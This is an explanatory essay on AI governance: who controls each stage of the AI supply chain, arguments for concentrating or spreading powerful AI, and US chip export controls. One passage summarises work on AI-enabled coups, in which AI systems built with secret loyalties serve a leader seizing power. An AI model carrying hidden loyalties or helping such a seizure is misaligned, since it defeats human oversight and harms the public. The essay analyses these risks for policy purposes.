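# Central points of control over AI as a tool of policy

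## How AI is built and supplied, and who can control each stage

A point of control is a place in the making and supply of artificial intelligence (AI) where one party can observe, permit, change or stop what others do. The owner of a data centre holds one because it can see who rents its computers and can switch them off. The company behind a chatbot holds another because it can close a user's account. A point of control with few holders and no ready substitute is a chokepoint, and the most capable AI systems depend on several. Governments already act through some of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists limits on chip sales to competing countries, public investment in domestic production, and subsidised access for users outside the big technology companies.

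Diffusion, the spread of an AI capability to more holders, weakens this kind of control because a government can supervise five firms more easily than fifty thousand. Policymakers and ethicists disagree about whether to slow diffusion or encourage it. Their disagreement depends partly on physical and commercial facts about how a model is built, which firms control each stage, and what that position lets a firm do.

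### From the lithography machine to the user

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A company building one needs a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training builds a model from data by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both use specialised chips, and the supply chain for those chips starts in the Netherlands.

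A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it, to makers of advanced processors and memory. ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML". The scale of the company's business gives some idea of what a newcomer would have to reproduce. In 2025 it sold 535 systems of all types, took in €32.7 billion and relied on 5,100 suppliers, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for that year. In October 2026 ASML warned that its planned output would fall short of AI-driven demand in both 2027 and 2028, as Euronews reported in *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026). Because chipmakers have no other supplier of EUV machines, a shortage gives ASML some influence over which factories expand first.

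The next stage is chip design. Most chip designers own no factory, so they pay another firm to make their chips, which they then sell or use themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, tracks chips from five companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia has few enough big customers to know them individually. Its top four or five brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

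The factory usually belongs to Taiwan's TSMC. Its share of the world's contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the market researcher TrendForce. South Korea's Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, as Evertiq reported in *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include chips for phones, cars and much else, and production of AI chips alone is probably more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that a single company made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026, AI server processors filled TSMC's production lines for several of its newest generations of chip, as the Taiwanese reporter 蘇 wrote in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026).

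Finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, Google's lead comes mostly from chips it designed itself. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts each into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. A recent Google chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, and they exclude smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

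The developer, the company that trains the model, need not own any of this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while the laboratories inside Google and Meta use their parent companies' hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been using the most. Developers also rent from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

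A final training run takes only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute capacity about evenly between serving users and research, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs.

Training produces a set of weights, stored as files. Anyone with the files and enough compute can run the model, which takes much less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands used to train a frontier model. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, an arrangement known as a hosted model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall the copies once they have been downloaded.

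The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it. This is often the developer, but the large cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, alongside open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer may then lack operational control over the machines that serve its model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that counting the compute used this way would raise the total attributable to OpenAI or Anthropic by about a quarter. Users are the last stage, and OpenAI's products alone have about one billion of them.

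| Stage | Firms that matter | What a holder can see | What a holder can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | One for EUV: ASML | Which chipmakers buy machines, and how many | Machines, parts and servicing |
| Chip design | Five whose chips Epoch AI tracks: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Direct buyers and the size of their orders | Chips and software support |
| Chip factory | One dominant: TSMC, with 72.5% of contract chipmaking (Q2 2026); then Samsung (5.9%) and SMIC (5.4%) | Each customer's designs and volumes | Production capacity |
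| Data centre | Five owners with 71% of AI compute (end of 2025) | Who rents, how many chips, for how long | New rentals, and continued use of chips already rented |
| Training run | Five leading developers, probably using under half of AI compute (end of 2025) | Data, methods, total compute, test results | The start or continuation of the run |
| Stored weights | The developer and any company hosting the model; for an open-weight model, anyone | Who opens or copies the files on its own systems | Further copies, as long as none has escaped |
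| Hosted service | The developers and a few large clouds | Accounts and payments; requests and answers where contract and law allow | Particular customers, countries or kinds of request |
| User | About one billion for OpenAI | Their own requests and the answers | Only their own use |

Those who control each stage of the supply chain differ in what they can see and how fast they can act. ASML can hold back any chipmaker that wants new EUV machines, including those whose chips have nothing to do with AI, but it cannot see the models eventually built with the chips, and refusing a sale does not affect machines already in use. A model provider may be able to read a dangerous request and block it within seconds, but only on models it serves itself. Between these stages, cloud companies rent out the chips in their data centres instead of selling them, so they can still withdraw them.

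### Why compute is singled out

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that compute is the most effective of these inputs for governments to use in governing AI, partly because it matters so much to AI development. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. The computation that chips provided per dollar took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Developers paid for them because the returns were fairly predictable. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute, roughly *L* ∝ *C*<sup>−α</sup>, where *L* is the error, *C* the compute and α a small positive constant. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion.

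The other, practical part of the case is that compute on this scale is detectable. A large cluster fills buildings the size of several football fields and needs cooling plant, permits and a heavy power supply. The paper's example, a planned Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, would draw more than 25 megawatts. OpenAI's whole fleet had reached 1,900 megawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and even a satellite photograph of the right building does not show which models run there. Finding that out requires monitoring the workloads, which raises privacy questions. Training spread across many smaller sites would also be harder to spot, if it became practical.

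Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. While a chip is busy with one customer's work, it is unavailable for another's. By contrast, once someone publishes data or an algorithm, copying it costs almost nothing and deleting the original achieves little. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

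It is quantifiable too. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and the rate at which they exchange data, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. The standard unit for training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run is simple multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

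An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at a precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 running for 90 days at 40% of peak performs 10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Someone who knows only the number of chips and the dates can calculate an upper limit on the training that could have happened there by assuming the chips ran at 100% of peak.

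The last property is the concentration of supply, which makes the other three easier to use. A government can start tracking advanced chips with the records of one dominant factory and a few designers. But all four are properties of industrial-scale compute, and the paper states that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little of it.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

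Sastry and colleagues sort what a government can do with compute into three capacities. One is visibility, the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI. Governments could increase visibility by requiring cloud companies to report any customer whose training run exceeds a set number of FLOP, or by creating an international register of who owns which chips.

Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when, and by whom. A state exercises it when it buys computing time for university researchers or withholds chips from a rival. The paper also includes under allocation any attempt to change the overall pace of AI progress, and a joint project in which several countries pool their compute.

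Enforcement is the ability to make developers and users comply with rules. One proposal is to build chips with a limit on their connections to other chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the limited chips could do useful work in a small group but would be unsuitable for a very large training run. Another proposal would require several parties to consent before a risky run could go ahead.

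These mechanisms vary widely in readiness. When the paper appeared in 2024, some were in pilot use and others still needed basic research. The co-authors disagreed about which would be desirable. They used "policymaker" broadly enough to include decision-makers at AI companies, who can observe, ration and refuse compute even when no law requires it.

### Using a hub to watch and using it to deny

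Political scientists described this kind of power before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied the networks that carry the world's money and information. These networks tend to develop hubs, a few intermediaries with far more connections than the rest, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the intermediaries that many others already use. Businesses build the networks for efficiency and profit, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for other purposes.

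Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. In what they call the panopticon effect, the state collects information that passes through the hub. In what they call the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub or penalises their use of it. (This term describes an act, whereas "chokepoint" on its own usually describes the place.) To do either, the state needs both a hub on its territory and domestic institutions, such as laws and agencies, that can compel the hub's operator to hand over data or drop a customer.

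Their two main cases differed for that reason. Banks around the world depend on the SWIFT network to send each other payment instructions, and the United States and its allies could both monitor that network and cut countries off from it, as long as they agreed. The United States could monitor the internet even without its allies' consent, because it could oblige American companies to supply information, but it had no institutions for demanding that those companies cut another country off.

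Jurisdiction over the AI chain is similarly uneven. ASML comes under Dutch law and TSMC under Taiwan's, while the United States is home to Nvidia, the five largest owners of compute, and the five leading developers or their parent companies. Washington extends its control to the foreign stages partly through export licences, which can bind foreign firms that rely on American technology. Governments can also use cloud companies as a hub to watch AI development, by requiring them to report large training runs, or to deny access to compute, by ordering them to stop renting to a given customer.

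### Three kinds of concentration

The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates the concentration of development, of services and of control. Development is concentrated if a few organisations build most of the leading models. Services are concentrated if few companies host models and sell access to them. Control, in the essay's sense, means directing the deployed systems and deciding what tasks they do. It would be most concentrated if every major system obeyed a single president, and least concentrated if billions of people each directed the systems they use.

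Control over AI can be concentrated in one respect and dispersed in another. An open-weight model may come from a single developer but reach the public through dozens of competing hosts. One company runs ChatGPT, but its users choose what it works on. Hardware ownership can also be more concentrated than hardware use. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, yet the five leading developers together probably used less than half of what was in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other work such as recommending videos or modelling proteins. Use may become more concentrated. Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 15 to 20%, and calculated that if two firms started with a combined 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total, their share would reach about 80% within five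 years.

A commenter on the essay objected that the three kinds form a chain of dependence, since a company that hosts a model can cut its users off at any time, so they have control only as long as the company allows it. The author replied by comparing a model to a rented server. Amazon has the final say over its machines, but it depends on its customers' fees and in practice lets them run what they want, and contracts or laws could bind it further. The objection seems to apply to disputes, when the host may decide whether the system runs at all, and the reply to ordinary use, when the customer decides what it does. The author acknowledged that outsiders can misjudge who has the last word, and that it might have been the government all along, since it could pass a law nationalising AI.

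## The arguments for few and for many holders of powerful AI

People who want powerful AI to stay in few hands mostly fear misuse. They argue that if enough people have a dangerous capability, one of them will eventually use it to cause a disaster. Those who want it in many hands mostly fear that a small group could overcharge everyone else, cut them off or seize power over them. Each side can support its fear with a short probability calculation, but the calculations lead to opposite conclusions, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether one holder can act alone.

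### One destructive holder among many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists abroad would rediscover the method, and some of the physicists put out of work would guess the reason for the ban. It could confiscate glass and batteries,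 but it would never find them all. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is roughly the present one. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves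 open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The number of holders matters because of the residual, the people who would use a city-destroying device if they had one. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. If the share is exactly one in a million, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one of them is one in 200,000 for a group of five and 63% for a group of a million.

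AI developers are neither random nor usually suicidal, but one of them could still cause a disaster through recklessness, a rogue employee or the theft of its weights. If each of *N* independent holders has a probability *p* of causing a disaster alone in a given year, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The term in brackets is the chance that one holder gets through the year safely, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that all of them do. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, the yearly risk is 4.9% for five holders and 63% for a hundred.

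If nothing changes, the risk from five holders over ten years is still 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. Limiting the number to five would therefore mostly gain time, and anyone who recommends it needs to explain how to use that time.

### Harm from holders who mean well

A disaster can happen without malice or carelessness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good, each of whom can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the value of the step with some error, so a harmful step will happen if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. A larger group is more likely to include such a member. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated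 what the item is worth.

In the paper's model, each agent's estimate is the true value *V*\* plus a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that one agent wrongly approves a harmful step is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This is the earlier formula, with *p* now the chance of an error of judgement. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly approves the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. One of the paper's imagined cases also involves twenty agents, all of them countries, and nineteen decide against cooling the planet with sulphate aerosols while the other goes ahead.

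One of the paper's real cases is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and all four kept the mechanism secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Several AI developers with comparable models would be in a similar position if each had to decide whether to release its model's weights, because a single release would make the capability public.

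Having fewer holders would weaken the curse, but Bostrom and colleagues focus on remedies that don't change the number. The agents can pool what they know. If they cannot communicate, each can assume that it is the most optimistic member of the group and demand stronger evidence before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, a lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value at above zero, while each of four agents should wait for an estimate above 1. The agents can also vote and follow the result, which in a simulated group of five did nearly as well as knowing the true value. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines the following February. Such norms work only if nearly everyone follows them, which is harder to arrange among a hundred holders than among five.

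The paper's main objection to its own advice is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, for example, most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, but that this would not make it good in general. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their admission about the historical record to defend unilateral action. The objection seems strongest for whistleblowing, because in an industry with five leading developers, a whistleblower may be one of the few sources outsiders have on what the developers are doing.

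### How far the 63% depends on its assumptions

The calculation for a hundred holders assumes that they are independent and equally risky, and that none can stop another. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer a great deal.

Holders of AI often share weaknesses. For example, a hundred companies running copies of one model share its flaws. In the extreme case, where all of them fail together or not at all, the yearly risk is 1%, the same as for a single holder, but a failure would mean a hundred incidents at once. Holders also share the uncertainty about whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model cannot help anyone cause a disaster, and a 10% chance that it gives each holder a yearly risk of 10%. The average risk per holder is still 1%, but the total risk is 4.1% for five holders and 10% for a hundred. Moving from five holders to a hundred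 multiplies the total risk by about 2.4, compared with 13 in the original calculation.

Differences in risk between holders matter even more for policy. Ninety-nine careful holders, each with a yearly risk of 0.1%, have a combined yearly risk of 9.4%. Adding one reckless holder with a 50% risk raises it to 55%. A government that could identify the reckless holder would reduce the risk far more by excluding it than by taking the technology away from fifty of the careful ones. This favors know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who a customer is before serving it, over a simple limit on the number of holders.

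Screening has limits too. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the person could kill a million, a hundred million or everyone alive. In the last case, one person could kill everyone, so halving the number of people willing to do it would still leave too many.

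The formula also leaves out defence. Suppose that whenever one holder attempts an attack, each of the others has an independent 5% chance of blocking it. With five holders, the yearly risk falls only from 4.9% to 4.0%. With a hundred, the 99 other holders stop more than 99% of attempts, and the yearly risk falls from 63% to 0.6%. Under this assumption, spreading the technology widely makes everyone safer. Much of the disagreement over how widely to share AI is about whether defence grows with the number of holders in this way, and the answer probably differs from one use of AI to another.

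### Restricting what favours the attacker

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a technology with both civilian and military uses should spread widely if it favours defenders, and be restricted if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

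The co-authors think attackers have the advantage in two areas. An engineered pathogen could spread long before anyone developed a treatment, and many existing viruses have no cure. Power grids and water systems often run software that goes unpatched for years or decades, because the operator cannot interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. They accept that defenders do better with frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. Their case is therefore strongest for restricting particular capabilities, such as expert help with virology, and much weaker for restricting AI in general.

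Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. It aims to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small pariah states, which they consider too unpredictable to deter. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smugglers. Developers would protect their model weights and research ideas from theft. Providers would train hosted models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check their customers, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous new user could not. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each of these defences to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what gets through.

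They want model weights protected against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but not necessarily against the most capable states. They argue that stopping those states could take years of extreme effort and would force American companies to part with many of their researchers, because at most of these firms a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They worry more about the weights being published than stolen, because nobody can undo publication and because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build biological weapons. They therefore propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

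Hendrycks and colleagues expect several major powers to hold advanced AI and to deter each other from a bid for monopoly. They reject a single government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that rivals could find such a project by satellite and would sabotage or attack it rather than accept another state's permanent dominance. They also say that nonproliferation is no permanent solution to misuse, but that it would give governments time to make critical infrastructure more robust and stockpile protective equipment. This answers the question raised by the 40% ten-year risk if governments use the time.

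### The danger from whoever is in control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the gravest fear about leaving powerful AI to a few holders, which is that they could use it to seize power. Until now, anyone who wanted to do so has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later deploys. Senior insiders could also keep the best capabilities in hacking, weapons development and strategy to themselves until they were strong enough to act. The paper recommends, among other things, that developers share access to their frontier systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent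 providers.

Bostrom gives a related warning about his own remedies. Some are narrow, such as having a few closely monitored providers synthesise DNA as a service, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. But a general defence against black balls would need far more effective policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, whose recordings AI would analyse in real time. The surveillance would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. It could also protect a despotic regime from rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

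He doesn't say whether the protection is worth this danger. He points out that the surveillance system would take years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning before it was needed. Society would therefore have to build a system that could be abused long before it knew whether it needed the protection.

The calculation that supports this fear starts with one controller who has a 10% chance of abusing the position. If three independent controllers, each with the same 10% chance, must all agree before anyone can use the system, abuse requires all three to want it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is a hundredth of the risk with one controller.

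Nearly all of the benefit comes from requiring all three to agree. If two of the three were enough, the risk would be 2.8%. If any one of them could act alone, it would be 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%, almost three times the risk with a single controller. Three companies that each own a frontier model are closer to this last case, since none needs the others' permission. They may still restrain one another by exposing or resisting abuse, which is presumably what people mean when they say that competition disperses power. But to get the risk down to 0.1%, a government has to give each controller a veto, which adding competitors does not do.

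The three controllers must also be independent. If one president appointed them all, or could threaten them all, they might give in together. Even a 2% chance of an event that makes all three give in would raise the total chance of that outcome from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

Vetoes can block good decisions as well as bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides when any member can spoil an initiative. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. If three controllers each have a veto and each independently and wrongly refuses 10% of beneficial proposals, 27% of those proposals will fail. One way to limit this problem is to choose the rule according to the decision. For example, starting a dangerous training run could require unanimous consent,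 and any one controller could stop it.

### Which harms grow with the number of holders

Bostrom's typology helps separate harms that depend on wide access from those that do not. Besides weapons that an individual could use, he describes a world in which the side that strikes first in a nuclear war survives almost unharmed. Two frightened states could cause a catastrophe in that world even if no one else had the technology. He also imagines a much worse form of global warming, in which no single person does serious harm but billions of people have a reason to add a little. The table combines these cases with the harms that worry advocates of wider access.

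| Harm | Who has to act | Effect of more holders |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with an easily used weapon | One malicious holder | Grows, unless the others can defend |
| Harmful publication or release | One over-optimistic holder | Grows, unless holders defer to the group |
| Damage that accumulates from many small acts | Many holders with ordinary motives | Grows |
| War in which striking first pays | Two powerful states | Already present with two |
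| Seizure of power | Whoever controls the system | Shrinks if the others can resist or must consent |
| Failure of an essential supplier | One firm or site breaking down | Shrinks if the alternatives do not share the fault |
| High prices and exclusion | A dominant supplier | Shrinks if the others truly compete |
| Loss of a beneficial decision | One holder with a veto | Grows with the number of vetoes |

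Most of these effects depend on what each holder can do by itself, so a government learns rather little from the number of holders alone. The harms also differ in how soon they become serious. High prices can already arise in a concentrated market, but the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe would require AI that could replace soldiers and officials.

### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

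Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason to let AI spread in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier general technologies did, and treat this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They argue that if they are right about AI, drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence will make matters much worse. In a slide from his talk on the paper, Narayanan summarizes the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

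*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, directly criticises chokepoints. They write that nonproliferation "is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Three independent defences that each stop only 60% of attacks together let through 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 6.4%, compared with 10% for a single chokepoint that stops 90%. If one of the three fails, the other two still work.

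Hendrycks and colleagues also want several layers of defence, so the dispute is largely about where to put them. They would put most of theirs in the AI supply chain, through chip tracking, guarded weights and filtered models. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the effort into the rest of society. The two approaches overlap in practice, since Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the time gained through nonproliferation to strengthen infrastructure.

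Narayanan and Kapoor also object to extraordinary interventions on principle. According to a summary by the commentator Stephen Downes, they define these as interventions that restrict an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. The alternative, resilience, is difficult because it needs investment from a much wider range of organisations, while a rule for five AI developers needs one regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They blame this on slow federal policymaking and on officials finding it easier to justify acting on AI companies than on society at large. They warn that continued neglect will eventually force governments into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

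People disagree about how much time there is to build defences. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and forecasts a profound jump in capabilities, beginning within two to ten years. If that is right, a chokepoint may be the only defence ready in time. Even if the forecast is wrong, the argument from slow diffusion has a gap, because a single attacker who adopts AI early is enough to cause harm. The defenders may well adopt it late, since institutions such as hospitals and banks may take decades to reorganise themselves around it.

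### Keeping the chokepoint but regulating it

Some writers accept that parts of the AI industry will stay concentrated and want to limit what the firms there can do. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, describes how the few companies that control chips, cloud computing and models can charge too much, favour their own products over those of customers who compete with them, and discourage new businesses that depend on them. It also warns of national security risks where production depends on one company or location, and of a few firms gaining too much influence over public information and politics.

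Antitrust law already forbids some of this behaviour, but courts apply it case by case, after the harm has begun, and a case can take years. The article therefore favours rules that apply in advance. Many come from the law of utilities, which has long governed businesses that tend towards monopoly:

- **Structural separation** keeps a company that controls an essential service out of businesses that depend on it. A cloud company might have to give up developing models that compete with those of its customers.
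- **Nondiscrimination and open access** require a company to serve customers on equal terms.
- **Interoperability** lets products from different companies work together, so that a customer can leave one supplier without rebuilding everything.
- **Rate regulation** limits what a company can charge.

The article adds user-owned cooperatives and public options, such as computing power that the state provides alongside private suppliers. It argues that openly released models are unlikely to do the same job, because they still run on chips and clouds that a few companies control.

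Utility rules address high prices and arbitrary exclusion while keeping the number of suppliers small enough for a government to supervise. They do less to prevent abuse by the government, which may find a closely regulated company easier to command. They could also conflict with nonproliferation, because a duty to serve everyone on equal terms is hard to combine with a duty to turn away dangerous customers. A law could reconcile the two by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and giving rejected customers a right of appeal, but whoever wrote the list would have much of the control over who could be refused. A regulator that deals with only a few firms may also come to serve their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture.

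### Dividing authority over it

Other proposals would take authority away from the companies altogether. The Distributed AI Research Institute and similar groups want the communities that AI affects to govern it, and activists in this movement propose small, specialised models that run on infrastructure the communities own. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* raises several practical objections. It is often unclear who belongs to the community, and an organised minority can dominate its meetings. Someone must also pay for the computers, set common technical standards and settle disputes between communities. The essay adds that small models may be unable to provide some of the public benefits of large ones.

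The essay itself favours dividing authority so that no company, government or community has complete control over any area of life. It draws on James Madison's defence of the American constitution in *Federalist* 51 and on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Ostrom found that in the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource governed it, learned through use what rules were needed, and had several overlapping ways to catch violations. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations allocate the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between them.

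For AI, this would mean relying on institutions that already exist. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools it considers unsafe. An insurer could charge doctors more if they ignore professional guidance on AI, and a public purchasing officer could reject products that fall short of a profession's standards. An AI company would then have to satisfy many separate bodies, and would gain less by capturing any one of them. A reader of the essay objected that Ostrom's fishermen wanted to preserve the fishery, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might declare them unsafe to keep their jobs.

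The Cosmos Institute concedes that these checks apply to how people use AI and that a few companies still produce the frontier models. A hospital can refuse to buy a model, but it has no say over how the developer guards the weights or what the developer's staff do with the model before release. The essay assigns weight security and limits on dangerous capabilities to a higher level, where states would have to act alone or together.

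## US export licences for AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required a government licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The seller must apply before shipping, and the government can refuse, attach conditions, or change its policy after the customer has made plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on applications. It has leverage because few companies design and make the leading chips. BIS has revised the controls many times under two presidents, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

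### Controlling chips that never enter the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the first controls mainly by China's military use of advanced computing, such as to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and speed up military planning. It also objected to the Chinese state's use of AI to monitor its citizens. Some earlier controls had applied only when an exporter knew its goods had a forbidden military use. The bureau argued that this no longer worked well because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. The new licence requirement therefore covered every buyer in China.

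Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, so an ordinary export control would not cover most of them. BIS therefore used a *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American jurisdiction to some goods made abroad. The 2022 rule covers a foreign-made chip if it meets three conditions. The chip must be the product of specified American software or technology, or of a factory whose main equipment is such a product. It must reach a performance threshold. The seller must know that the chip, or a computer it will go into, is bound for China. Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because engineers design chips with American software and factories make them with American machines. A chipmaker could escape the rule only by replacing those tools, which no leading chipmaker has done.

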